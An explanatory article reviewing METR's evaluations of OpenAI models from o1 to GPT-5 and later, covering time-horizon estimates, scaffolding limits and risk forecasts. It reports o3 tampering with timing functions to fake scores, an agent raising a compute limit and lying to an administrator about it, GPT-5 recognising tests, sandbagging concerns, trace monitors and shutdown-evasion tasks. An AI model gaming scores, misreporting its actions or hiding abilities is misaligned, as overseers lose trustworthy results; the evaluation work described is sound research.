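On Cybench, o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models solved, and three more, all in cryptography. It also kept solving new challenges late in its attempts, after the other models had mostly levelled off. But on the UK institute's own hacking tasks, it did no better than the best existing models. It solved 79% of the easiest tasks at least once in ten attempts, compared with 90% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

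On MLAgentBench and the shorter UK tasks, o1 matched or slightly trailed the other two models in an average attempt, but beat them when given several attempts. We would expect this pattern from a capable model that often makes mistakes. But most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, so they support METR's diagnosis only weakly.

A clearer sign comes from "Bugged Tools", a family of UK tasks in which the agent has to answer correctly even though its tools may be faulty. o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 73% for o1-preview and 72% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without this family, o1's average on the shorter tasks rises to 58%, which puts it slightly ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (57%) instead of behind.

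Another task family, METR's own "Avoid Shutdown", is close to its main concern. The agent must set up a program that keeps writing a particular value to a file after the agent has been shut down, while an adversary may try to stop the program. o1 succeeded in 11% of attempts, up from 2% for o1-preview but below the 21% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already public.

The government test is not fully independent of METR's, because the UK institute adapted just over half of its task families from METR. But the institutes reached the same conclusion as METR about the limits of their testing. The UK institute wrote that it could not assess the full extent of o1's hacking abilities in the time it had. Both institutes expected real users to find ways to improve the model's performance, and they warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that o1 was safe to release.

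### Can a test like this serve as an alarm?

The o1-preview results worried some outside commenters for reasons that went beyond o1. They pointed out that METR had not managed to resolve the spurious failures in the time it had. One purpose of testing a new model is to warn people if it has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that warning may come too late if evaluators need weeks to learn how to test each new kind of model.

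METR first ran o1-preview in roughly its existing setup, and the model scored below older models. A developer who relied on that score would have concluded that o1-preview was a step backwards. This helps answer a commenter who asked why the work should take so long when METR could just plug the new model into its existing setup.

The blogger thezvi made a similar criticism in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* in December 2024, and considered METR's results the most important part of the card. The post wrongly assumed that METR had tested the final version of o1, but its main argument doesn't depend on that. It argued that if most failures were spurious, fixing even some would be a big improvement, and that if the problem was unfamiliar tool formats, it would be very easy to fix. The post predicted that o1 would soon do much better than the two-hour level, plausibly reaching four hours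 or more.

On this view, fixable failures could make evaluators underestimate every new model. A company might then release a model that a few modest adjustments would make dangerous. The blogger suspected that the same problem had affected OpenAI's low ratings for autonomy and cybersecurity, and thought o1 might deserve a medium rating, though probably not a high one. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model rated medium, so correcting that mistake would not have changed its decision about o1. But rating a model medium when it deserved a high rating would have let OpenAI release a model that its rules were meant to keep back.

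A METR researcher who replied online agreed with much of this. The researcher had seen substantial improvements in o1-preview after only a few days of human effort, and thought it was reasonable to worry about underestimating new models. After o1-preview's release, other developers had used their own scaffolds to substantially improve its coding, and the researcher expected comparable gains for o1. But better scaffolding had not yet led to anything groundbreaking.

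The researcher disagreed about how easy the failures would be to fix. METR used "spurious" broadly, to include many problems that small changes to a scaffold would not solve. With earlier models, a little effort had fixed about half of the spurious failures. In the invented example above, that would raise the score from 40% to about 54%, which is still a large correction but much smaller than one might expect from the 70% figure.

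The researcher conceded the more basic problem. Nobody can try every reasonable prompt, so an argument that a model lacks an ability usually depends on the claim that the evaluators tried as hard as anyone will after release. That is almost never true, because users collectively have far more time and money than a few evaluators.

The researcher proposed giving evaluators some advantage over the public to make up for this, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests or permission to fine-tune it a little. OpenAI had done something similar in its own early biology tests by giving experts a model that hadn't been trained to refuse. The researcher said outside evaluators rarely get a substantial advantage, for practical and economic reasons.

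Another option is to set the alarm well below the level that would be dangerous. Barnes had said that she felt fairly comfortable about models that couldn't do what a person can do in a day. o1's score matched that of people given two hours, which left some margin for error, but it is hard to know how much is enough. A few days of work had raised o1-preview's performance from below that of the public models to level with the best of them, and METR had not measured what several months of work would do. The margin was easier to accept for o1 than it would be for a model that matched people given six hours.

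## What did METR find in GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini?

METR put GPT-4.5's 50% time horizon at about 30 minutes. Seven weeks later it put o4-mini's at about 1 hour 15 minutes and o3's at about 1 hour 30 minutes, longer than those of other public models. o3 cheated in some attempts, and METR counted those as failures. METR did not think the results pointed to a significant catastrophic risk from o3, but it warned that a model's outputs might not reveal that it was deliberately hiding its abilities.

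### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025. OpenAI built it mainly by scaling up pretraining, so it knew more than GPT-4o, but it still answered without a reasoning trace. OpenAI (2025) states in the system card that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, because o1 and other reasoning models did better on most of its tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 low risk for model autonomy.

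METR had access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for a week and ran what the system card describes as quick experiments on METR's general autonomy and AI research tasks. It used a scaffold optimised for o1. The model's results fell between those of GPT-4o and o1, and METR estimated its time horizon at around 30 minutes.

METR had not yet published its paper on time horizons, so readers of the card had little to compare this figure with. An updated version of that paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), gives horizons of 9 minutes for GPT-4o, 39 minutes for o1, and 29 minutes for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4.5's horizon was therefore about the same as that of the Claude model, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

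The comparison with o1 is a little unfair to GPT-4.5. METR had put weeks of engineering time into getting good performance from o1 but did no comparable work on GPT-4.5, which might have scored higher in a scaffold designed around its weaknesses.

### Does it matter that OpenAI got similar results?

OpenAI also shared some of its own benchmark results for GPT-4.5, and METR's results seemed to be in line with them. This was a useful check because a week of quick experiments is weak evidence by itself. The agreement makes it less likely that OpenAI seriously misjudged the model. It also makes it less likely that METR's scaffold was badly unsuited to GPT-4.5, since the model would then probably have done much worse in METR's tests than OpenAI's results suggested.

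It was also an easy check to pass. o1's horizon was more than four times as long as GPT-4o's, so GPT-4.5 would have been "between" them with a horizon of 12 minutes or 35. The estimate for any one of the three models could be far off without changing their order.

Both sets of results could also be too low. OpenAI tried several prompts and scaffolds in its own tests, but its results were still a lower bound, as they had been for o1, and so were METR's. Two lower bounds can agree closely even if both are far below what the model can do. A model that deliberately underperformed for both testers would produce the same agreement. And because OpenAI shared only a subset of its results, METR couldn't know whether the rest would have matched.

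A moderate underestimate of GPT-4.5's capabilities would not have hidden a new danger, because o1 was stronger on these tasks and had been public for almost three months. METR could not rely on the same reasoning for o3, because no public model was stronger.

### o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. Both can use tools while reasoning, for example by searching the web or running a short program, and then reason further from the result. This change was promising for METR's evaluations because trouble with tools had caused many of the failures of o1-preview and o1.

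METR tested earlier checkpoints of both models over 15 days, by OpenAI's count. OpenAI (2025) reports in the models' system card that METR found capabilities "exceeding those of other public models" and above what METR had projected from the earlier trend. The best comparison is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released less than two months before. Its time horizon was just under an hour.

A model with a 50% horizon of 90 minutes still fails many shorter tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If o3 was typical, it could complete tasks of only about 15 to 23 minutes with 80% reliability.

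METR used an updated task suite, so these figures aren't directly comparable with its earlier ones. It had added newer tasks, clarified instructions and fixed bugs, without deliberately making the suite harder or easier. METR reran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the updated tasks to keep the comparison with that model fair. It also ran o3 and o4-mini on the original tasks to compare those models with the old trend.

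One reader found another possible source of unfairness. METR seemed to have allowed o3 and o4-mini up to 16 million tokens per attempt, compared with 2 million for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A METR researcher replied that METR had set the 2 million limit to be more than agents needed, and mostly didn't expect a larger budget to help, though the choice might be out of date. Most of the models that Kwa and colleagues studied stopped improving long before they reached their limits, which partly supports this reply. So the different budgets are unlikely to explain most of o3's lead.

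### How far ahead was o3?

METR later retested o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with different tasks and software, which provides a rare check on how stable the result is. The figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR used the Vivaria software in 2025 and later replaced it with Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute.

| Tasks | Software | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | 95% interval for o3 | o3's lead |
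|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite (170 tasks) | Vivaria | 56 min | 94 min | 49 to 171 min | 1.7 times |
| Original suite (170 tasks) | Inspect | 59 min | 78 min | 39 to 150 min | 1.3 times |
| New suite (228 tasks) | Vivaria | 56 min | 116 min | 72 to 192 min | 2.1 times |
| New suite (228 tasks) | Inspect | 57 min | 119 min | 73 to 201 min | 2.1 times |

o3 was ahead every time, but its lead varied from about a third to more than double. On the original tasks, its average score was significantly higher in Vivaria than in Inspect, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was not. METR concluded that o3 was somewhat sensitive to its scaffold, including the wording of its prompts. So the finding that o3 was the stronger model held up well, but the April figure of an hour and a half was only a rough estimate.

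The choice of tasks made more difference here than the software did, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies that choice as the main source of uncertainty in general.

### Was o3 above the trend?

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of 39 minutes. At that rate of growth, a leading model would have had a horizon of about an hour by April 2025, but o3's was about 110 minutes in the same paper.

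METR calculated a p-value of 0.006, meaning that a model following the long-run trend would land this far above it only about 6 times in 1,000. The result held up when METR gave models partial credit on tasks instead of scoring them pass or fail.

However, o3 looks less unusual if the trend line starts later. METR estimated the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 using its very short tasks, and one commenter who removed both models found that o3 was basically on the line through the rest. That would mean o3 was part of a faster trend that had begun before it.

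Kwa and colleagues suggest that growth may have been faster because developers had begun using reinforcement learning to reward models for reaching goals that take many steps. This training might keep producing gains, or it might be a one-time boost that ends once developers have made the easy improvements.

A METR researcher guessed in an online discussion of the results that horizons would now double every three or four months, but only on well-defined, automatically scored tasks, which companies can easily train on. The researcher expected progress on more realistic work to stay at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, partly because, in their experience, models were improving faster on METR's tests than at helping with METR's own code. If this is right, o3's horizon overstates how much more dangerous it was than its predecessors, because a model acting on its own in the real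 world would face many problems that nobody had set up for it or could score automatically.

The first half of the guess was about right. The researcher calculated that if time horizons doubled every three and a half months, models would reach 16 hours in about a year, and METR's tasks could no longer measure them. METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, less than 13 months after o3's release. The time horizon doesn't test the second half, because nearly all of METR's tasks are well defined.

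### Why did o3 look weak on RE-Bench?

METR's report on o3 and o4-mini also charted average scores on RE-Bench, METR's suite of AI research engineering tasks. o3's average was among the lowest on the chart, about level with o1-preview's. o4-mini did better, but mostly because of one task, speeding up a kernel (a small program that runs a calculation on a graphics chip). Some readers couldn't see how o3 could score so low on RE-Bench and still have the longest time horizon. One wondered whether OpenAI had trained o4-mini on kernel problems to improve its score.

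METR's answer was that the RE-Bench chart covered only five tasks, while the horizon came from a suite of almost 200. Luck affects a score much more when there are so few tasks. Suppose a model can do 40% of all tasks of a certain kind and always fails the rest. If an evaluator picks five of these tasks at random, the model has about a one in three chance of scoring 20% or less, and nearly the same chance of scoring 60% or more. With 200 tasks, it would score between 33% and 47% about 95% of the time. METR's real suite is less precise than this because many of its tasks are related, but it is still far more informative than five tasks.

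The uneven scores on RE-Bench make the problem worse. According to the *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, METR's paper on the benchmark, most of the agents' solutions score close to 0, and a few are very successful. One good result can therefore greatly change an average over five tasks, as it did for o4-mini.

Readers also asked why a modest difference in scores produced such a large difference in time horizon. The success rates in the paper by Kwa and colleagues help to explain this:

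| Model | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 46% | 11% |
| o1 | 54% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 4% |
| o4-mini | 61% | 27% |
| o3 | 65% | 40% |

On HCAST, the broader of the two suites, o3 was only 7 percentage points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a model can have a much longer horizon without a much higher average success rate. If o3's success rate falls with task length about as steeply as GPT-5's, doubling its horizon would raise its success rate on any one task by at most 14 percentage points. The increase would be much smaller on very easy and very hard tasks, so the average would rise by less than 14 points.

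A METR researcher added that o3 and o4-mini had solved some tasks longer than an hour on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored almost zero. These included a few tasks longer than four hours that no earlier model had done well on. This is better evidence of progress than the fitted horizon alone, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the fitted curve.

The RE-Bench column has o3 well ahead of every other model, unlike the chart, but the two use different measures. The chart shows average scores, while the paper counts the share of attempts that at least matched the average person after seven to nine hours. A model that often fails completely but sometimes does very well will look better on the paper's measure than on an average. The paper also uses all seven RE-Bench tasks. These differences may not explain the whole gap, and cheating could account for some of the rest.

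The RE-Bench chart covers only five tasks, so it is weak grounds for doubting o3's time horizon. But with so few tasks, METR also had little evidence about how well o3 could do hard AI research, one of the two abilities it worries about most. The researcher who discussed the long tasks suspected that OpenAI had trained the models on problems more like HCAST than RE-Bench. If so, o3's time horizon would be a poor guide to its research ability, but five tasks were too few to settle the question.

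### How much did cheating affect the scores?

METR detected reward hacking in roughly 1% of o3's attempts. On the kernel task, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. In some of these, it replaced the timing functions so its program appeared to run in almost no time. METR scored successful hacks as 0.

o3's overall hacking rate combines very different rates on METR's two task suites. METR put the rate at 0.7% on HCAST and more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, or about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually resorted to hacking in every attempt.

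Scoring hacks as 0 could therefore lower o3's RE-Bench average considerably. If five of a task's 24 attempts count as 0, the task's score falls by about a fifth, assuming those attempts would otherwise have scored as well as the rest. That lowers a five-task average by only about 4%, but a task on which every attempt scored 0 for cheating would lower it by a fifth. One commenter suggested that this scoring was why o3 did worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the chart, though it could also have been chance.

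A low score on a task that o3 usually cheated on therefore reveals more about its behaviour than about its ability.

Hacks that METR missed would make o3 look too capable. On RE-Bench, METR looked for suspiciously high scores and read through those attempts. It couldn't do this on HCAST, where scores stop at 1, so a successful hack gets the same score as an honest success. There it had Claude 3.7 Sonnet flag suspicious attempts for people to review. When METR tried both methods on a set of RE-Bench attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both caught the same two hacks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone caught two more, and the search for high scores alone caught one more.

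METR acknowledged that its counts might therefore be significant underestimates. Undercounting could especially affect o3's 40% success rate on RE-Bench. Kwa and colleagues don't say how they treated hacked attempts when calculating that rate. Even if they excluded every hack METR caught, a moderate number of missed cases would make a difference at a hacking rate of about 30%.

### METR's verdict on o3

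METR did not think its results indicated that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks. This fits with what Barnes had said, that it would be fairly reassuring if a model couldn't do what a person can do in a day. An eight-hour time horizon would be about two and a half doublings above o3's.

The margin did not last long. At one doubling every 207 days, models would have reached a time horizon of eight hours about 16 months after o3. But METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its published estimates in February 2026, ten months after o3's release, and its corrected estimate for that model is about 12 hours. METR's verdict on o3 gave little assurance about the models that would soon follow.

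Pattern Labs, a security company, also tested o3 on hacking challenges. OpenAI reports that the model solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would be of only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decided that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement.

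METR warned that the cheating raised the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could to achieve some goal. METR noticed no sign of this in o3's outputs, but it said that sandbagging wouldn't necessarily be detectable there. A wrong answer looks much the same whether the agent couldn't solve the problem or chose not to. METR thought that reliable detection would probably require analyzing the model's internal reasoning. It also cautioned that tests of a fully trained model can support only limited assurances about safety.

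Sandbagging is a more serious problem for a safety test than the spurious failures METR had seen in o1. Spurious failures affect dangerous and harmless tasks alike, and evaluators can find many of them by reading the attempts. A model sandbagging to appear safe could fail only the tasks that would cause alarm and make those failures look ordinary.

Apollo Research's tests of o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI summarised in the same card, showed that this concern was more than theoretical. When Apollo gave the models a goal and strongly encouraged them to pursue it, they sometimes sandbagged evaluations or sabotaged tasks if doing so served the goal and they could plausibly deny it. In one test, an agent had 100 computing credits and was told not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, and when an administrator asked about the unusual usage, it replied that it had stayed within the original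 amount. Apollo still thought the models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through scheming.

These results don't show that o3 sandbagged in METR's tests, where it had no such goal. The cheating that METR found was also aimed at raising scores, while a model trying to look weak would lower them. This makes widespread sandbagging unlikely. It is weaker evidence against sandbagging on a few especially worrying tasks, because a model could try for high scores on most of the suite and hold back on those.

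## What did METR conclude about GPT-5, and on what grounds?

METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research more than tenfold, by escaping human control and running on its own, or by misleading researchers and sabotaging their work. It thought the same was probably true of a slightly stronger successor. METR based these conclusions on its estimate that GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, on a review of the model's reasoning, and on information from OpenAI.

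GPT-5 is a system of several models, with a router that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. METR spent three weeks testing the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, which is the successor to o3 according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). "GPT-5" below refers to this model.

### From ability to catastrophe

In its earlier reports, METR mainly measured how capable a model was, and it judged o3's danger from the score with little further argument. For GPT-5, METR started from three ways a model could cause great harm and asked whether GPT-5 was capable of any of them.

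- **AI research:** A model could make AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI.
- **Rogue replication:** A model could obtain and keep the resources to run independently of people while evading shutdown. METR had been testing for early signs of this since GPT-4.
- **Deception and sabotage:** A model could significantly mislead researchers about its abilities, for example by sandbagging, or sabotage the development of later AI systems.

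In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR described the first two as precursors to an AI takeover. METR thought a model capable of neither probably posed little takeover risk, though there could be routes to takeover that it had not considered.

METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be capable of any of the three. Its fourth conclusion was that this was true "with some margin" and would probably remain true after some further incremental development. METR defined incremental development as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, with no important changes to the model's design or to what it could access.

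This fourth conclusion is narrower than it may seem. GPT-5's horizon was 1.5 times as long as o3's, so another step of the same size would give a horizon of about 3 hours 20 minutes. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, that step would take about four months. METR also acknowledged that the definition is circular, because the limit depends on how capable the next model turns out to be. A developer therefore can't tell whether a project is covered until it has built and tested the model.

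### What has to be true for the argument to work

METR gave three grounds for its conclusions: GPT-5's abilities were on trend and seemed far from sufficient for the threats, its reasoning traces contained little evidence of sandbagging, and OpenAI's background information gave no new cause for concern. The full argument depends on five claims.

| Claim | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| GPT-5's time horizon is roughly 2 hours 15 minutes | Nobody knows how far GPT-5 is from being dangerous |
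| GPT-5 fails the hardest tasks because it can't do them | The score may reflect the limits of the test, and a much stronger model could have scored the same |
| The threats require far more ability than this | Even an accurate score is not reassuring |
| GPT-5 wasn't underperforming on purpose | The score reflects what GPT-5 was willing to show, and the conclusion about sandbagging is wrong |
| OpenAI knew of nothing that contradicted METR's results | METR may have missed a better way to use the model, or some reason not to trust its reasoning traces |

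### Was the score far too low?

The 95% interval for GPT-5's horizon ran from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. An error of that size would not change METR's conclusions. In November, METR wrote that even a 20-hour horizon would be below what it considered necessary for AI research automation or rogue replication, and 20 hours is about nine times the estimate for GPT-5.

Later work by outsiders suggests that the estimate could be wrong by somewhat more than the interval implies. METR treats the time people need for each task as known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested what happens if those times are systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. Models' horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would put GPT-5's horizon anywhere between about one and five hours.

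The gap between 2 hours and 20 hours also seems to reflect a real difference in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rose steadily with length above 30 minutes. A fairly small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement.

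METR's bigger worry was that GPT-5 might be getting close to the limit of what the test tasks could measure. When a model can do nearly every task in a test, the ones it still fails are often those with mistakes in them. A much stronger model would fail those too, so its score would hardly be higher.

METR therefore classified the model's failures and found at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never completed because of what METR was confident were real limits of the model. With o1, METR had judged about 70% of the failures spurious and could not set an upper limit on the model's ability. It was in a better position with GPT-5, because a stronger model would still have had these seven tasks left to solve. But seven tasks are few, and if a model had solved them all, METR would have had little idea how much more it could do.

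Three months later, while testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR identified a different set of seven faulty tasks. Removing them raises GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, to just under three hours.

METR also estimated the longest horizon its suite could measure by constructing a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. This agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or more than 15 without the faulty tasks. Both figures are too high, because taking the best result on each task favors lucky runs and may include some cheating. They still suggest that the suite could have measured a longer horizon than GPT-5's.

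Two other results support this conclusion. GPT-5 failed every attempt at two software projects that METR estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, and a text-based adventure game. OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on 20 problems that had each delayed one of its major projects by at least a day, such as a training run behaving strangely for no obvious reason. GPT-5 solved 2%, the best result of any model OpenAI tested. Because these problems come from real AI research, this is some of the most direct evidence that GPT-5 could not have made OpenAI's researchers ten times as fast.

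### How much ability would the threats require?

METR has no experiment that shows how long a time horizon must be before a model is dangerous, so it relied on arguments about what each threat would involve. It set out these arguments most fully in November.

For AI research, the main argument is that people would still have too much work left for a tenfold speedup. Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, and an AI agent can instantly do all of it except 15 hours of checking. The researcher is then at most 6.7 times as fast. For a tenfold speedup, the human work must take at most 10 hours. METR thought that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail would take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. A tenfold speedup would therefore require AI to do nearly all of the engineering with very little supervision, but an agent that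 fails half of its two-hour tasks needs a lot of supervision.

METR could also cite its own trial, described in its *Progress Report* (2025), in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own software with and without early-2025 AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it was making them faster. In a related test, METR had an agent attempt similar work. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a human review.

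That trial used tools older than GPT-5, and its result soon went out of date. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer models were speeding developers up, probably by more than METR's data showed, because some developers kept work out of the study if they expected AI to help with it. This weakens one of the grounds for the conclusion about AI research but doesn't overturn the conclusion, since a model can help considerably and still be far from making people ten times as fast.

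METR's argument about rogue replication was mostly about reliability. A rogue model would have to earn money, rent computers and hide from people trying to find it, and one bad mistake could end the attempt. An agent that succeeds at each of ten necessary steps 80% of the time gets through all ten only 11% of the time. METR also noted that agents able to solve hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

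This evidence supports the view that benchmark scores overstate what agents can do in the real world. It is good evidence about GPT-5 because the model's time horizon was so short, but it is less useful for deciding how long a horizon would be too long. METR chose its 20-hour figure by judgment, based on experience with earlier models.

### Was GPT-5 holding back?

METR had warned in its o3 report that a model's outputs might not reveal sandbagging. For GPT-5, OpenAI let METR see the reasoning traces in some of the tests. METR used a monitor based on o4-mini to read the traces from 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. The review also found many cases of cheating, so the wording of the traces did not hide all misbehaviour.

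METR's staff also read some of the traces themselves and found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach depending on what kind of test it thought it was in. In one run, it correctly identified its environment as the "well-known Metr" challenge "Fix Embedding", which is one of the RE-Bench tasks. In other runs, it guessed the wrong test or the wrong organisation.

A model must be able to recognise tests to underperform only when tested, though recognising a test is not itself sandbagging. Results from Apollo Research in the same system card make this ability more of a concern. GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of Apollo's tests, compared with 8% for o3, but it showed less awareness of being tested in the runs where it took covert actions. Apollo saw this as some evidence that GPT-5 behaved better when it identified a run as a test, although the result is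 only a correlation.

How much the clean review proves depends partly on whether the monitor would notice sandbagging in a trace. METR reported in November that a different monitor, based on GPT-5, had caught 79% of a set of artificial examples. If the o4-mini monitor was roughly as good, it could easily have missed one case, but it would probably have caught some if GPT-5 had reasoned about sandbagging in dozens of runs.

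The other question is whether sandbagging would appear in the trace at all. METR had studied this separately by giving models clues to problems that they could not otherwise solve. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough for a monitor to tell that it had used it. Working out which tasks to fail, and how to make the failures look natural, would probably require this kind of reasoning, but simply not trying hard might not. GPT-5's traces also contained some non-standard language, which makes them harder to interpret.

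METR argued that GPT-5 wasn't capable enough to deliberately undermine the test results. It believed that faking them consistently and strategically without being caught would be well beyond current models. But it had taken no rigorous countermeasures against this, and it thought that a sufficiently capable model could do it.

There is a risk of circularity here, because METR's tests are part of the reason for thinking that GPT-5 wasn't capable enough to fake them. The argument therefore needs support from outside the tests. Some comes from experience with earlier models, which were bad at hiding complicated reasoning. The rest came from OpenAI, which answered a checklist of METR's questions about the model. Its answers supported three assumptions:

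- OpenAI had not suppressed the relevant abilities, and had not directly trained GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces.
- GPT-5's abilities were in line with the increase in effective training compute, so there was no reason to expect a sudden jump in its ability to sandbag or sabotage research.
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results, and of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve the model's performance.

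If the first answer was wrong, clean traces would be weak evidence, because the model might have learned to keep incriminating reasoning out of them. If the second was wrong, METR could not assume that GPT-5 resembled the models it already understood. If the third was wrong, the time horizon could be a serious underestimate. METR thought OpenAI's answers gave it much more confidence than it could have in earlier evaluations.

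Outsiders could partly check the second answer. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 if developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning. Progress was somewhat faster than in previous years, with horizons doubling about every 135 days, but there were no very large jumps. This fits OpenAI's account of GPT-5 as an on-trend model, though it can't show whether the model was hiding something.

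### Did the forecast hold up?

OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, 1.2 times GPT-5's. This was a smaller step than the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR judged the new model a low-risk incremental improvement, as it had predicted in August for the next stage of development.

METR then made a more useful forecast, which covered the next six months instead of an amount of improvement. It estimated a worst case in three steps:

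1. It resampled its data many times, as it does for its ordinary intervals. Each sample gave a plausible horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models.
2. It projected each sample forward, starting 60 days before the model's release, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model internally by then.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, so that only one sample in 40 gave a longer horizon.

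The result was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of this calculation would stay below 20 hours, and used 20 hours as its upper limit. On that basis, it considered AI research automation and rogue replication unlikely over the period. It left out general sabotage of AI companies, which it had assessed for GPT-5, because it had found it hard to decide what such an assessment should cover.

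In its forecast, METR assumed no exceptional breakthrough and no especially large increase in computing power. It also pointed out that it had been projecting from the trend for only about eight months.

A worst case should be well above the actual result, as it was for OpenAI's public models. METR added GPT-5.4 to its published estimates on 10 April 2026. Smith, in an AI-generated article for the news site gentic.news, put the model's time horizon at about 5.7 hours when METR counted cheating as failure. A horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would grow in five months to about four and a half hours if it doubled every seven months, and to about six and a half hours if it doubled every four.

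METR measured GPT-5.4 on its newer task suite, which tends to give longer horizons. METR found that the new suite raised its estimates for GPT-5 by 55% and for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. Raising the worst case by the same percentages gives between 15 and 21 hours, or up to a fifth less after METR's March 2026 correction. This adjustment makes the forecast look slightly safer, but counting GPT-5.4's hacks as successes makes it look less safe, because the model's horizon then rises to about 13 hours.

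METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, so if the 60-day allowance was about right, OpenAI had a similar model internally by the end of April.

Under METR's usual rule for cheating, the estimate of 11.3 hours is below the worst case, but its interval extends to twice the 20-hour limit. The other two ways of scoring cheating give estimates far above that limit. METR (2026) did not consider any of these figures robust, so the figures can neither confirm nor refute the forecast. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

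The forecast covered only OpenAI, and a competitor came close to the worst case sooner. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses METR's estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the leading model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative. A developer or government that treated METR's worst case as a limit on the whole industry would have had almost no margin left after three months.

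The condition that the trend not break may also have failed during the forecast period. OpenAI has published data on how well 13 of its pretrained models, before any further training, predict text from its codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the models' error has been falling about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Better prediction doesn't translate directly into a longer time horizon, but METR could not have anticipated this kind of change by extrapolating the trend.

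By November 2026, the 20-hour limit was out of date. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in METR's newest measurements, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed tasks that take people about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The models still did worse than people on work that required judgment. METR's case for GPT-5 relied on a wide gap between the model's score and a dangerous one, and METR can't rely on the same gap for later models.

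Newer evidence about the tenfold threat is available, but it comes from Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. This estimate is not directly comparable with METR's threshold, which concerns how much faster researchers work, because researchers could be much more than twice as fast while a shortage of computing power held back overall progress. The estimate is also hard for readers to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

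## How long did METR have, and which version did it test?

METR had between one and three weeks with most of these models, and it usually tested an earlier checkpoint than the one OpenAI released. It had two weeks in late summer 2024, one week for GPT-4.5, three weeks for GPT-5, and two weeks in November 2025.

The lengths below are OpenAI's, except where the table names METR.

| Model | Version METR tested | Time |
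|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1-mini | An early o1-preview from 26 August 2024, o1-mini from 28 August, o1-preview itself from 3 September | Until 9 September: 14, 12 and 6 days |
| o1 | An earlier checkpoint | No length in OpenAI's system card |
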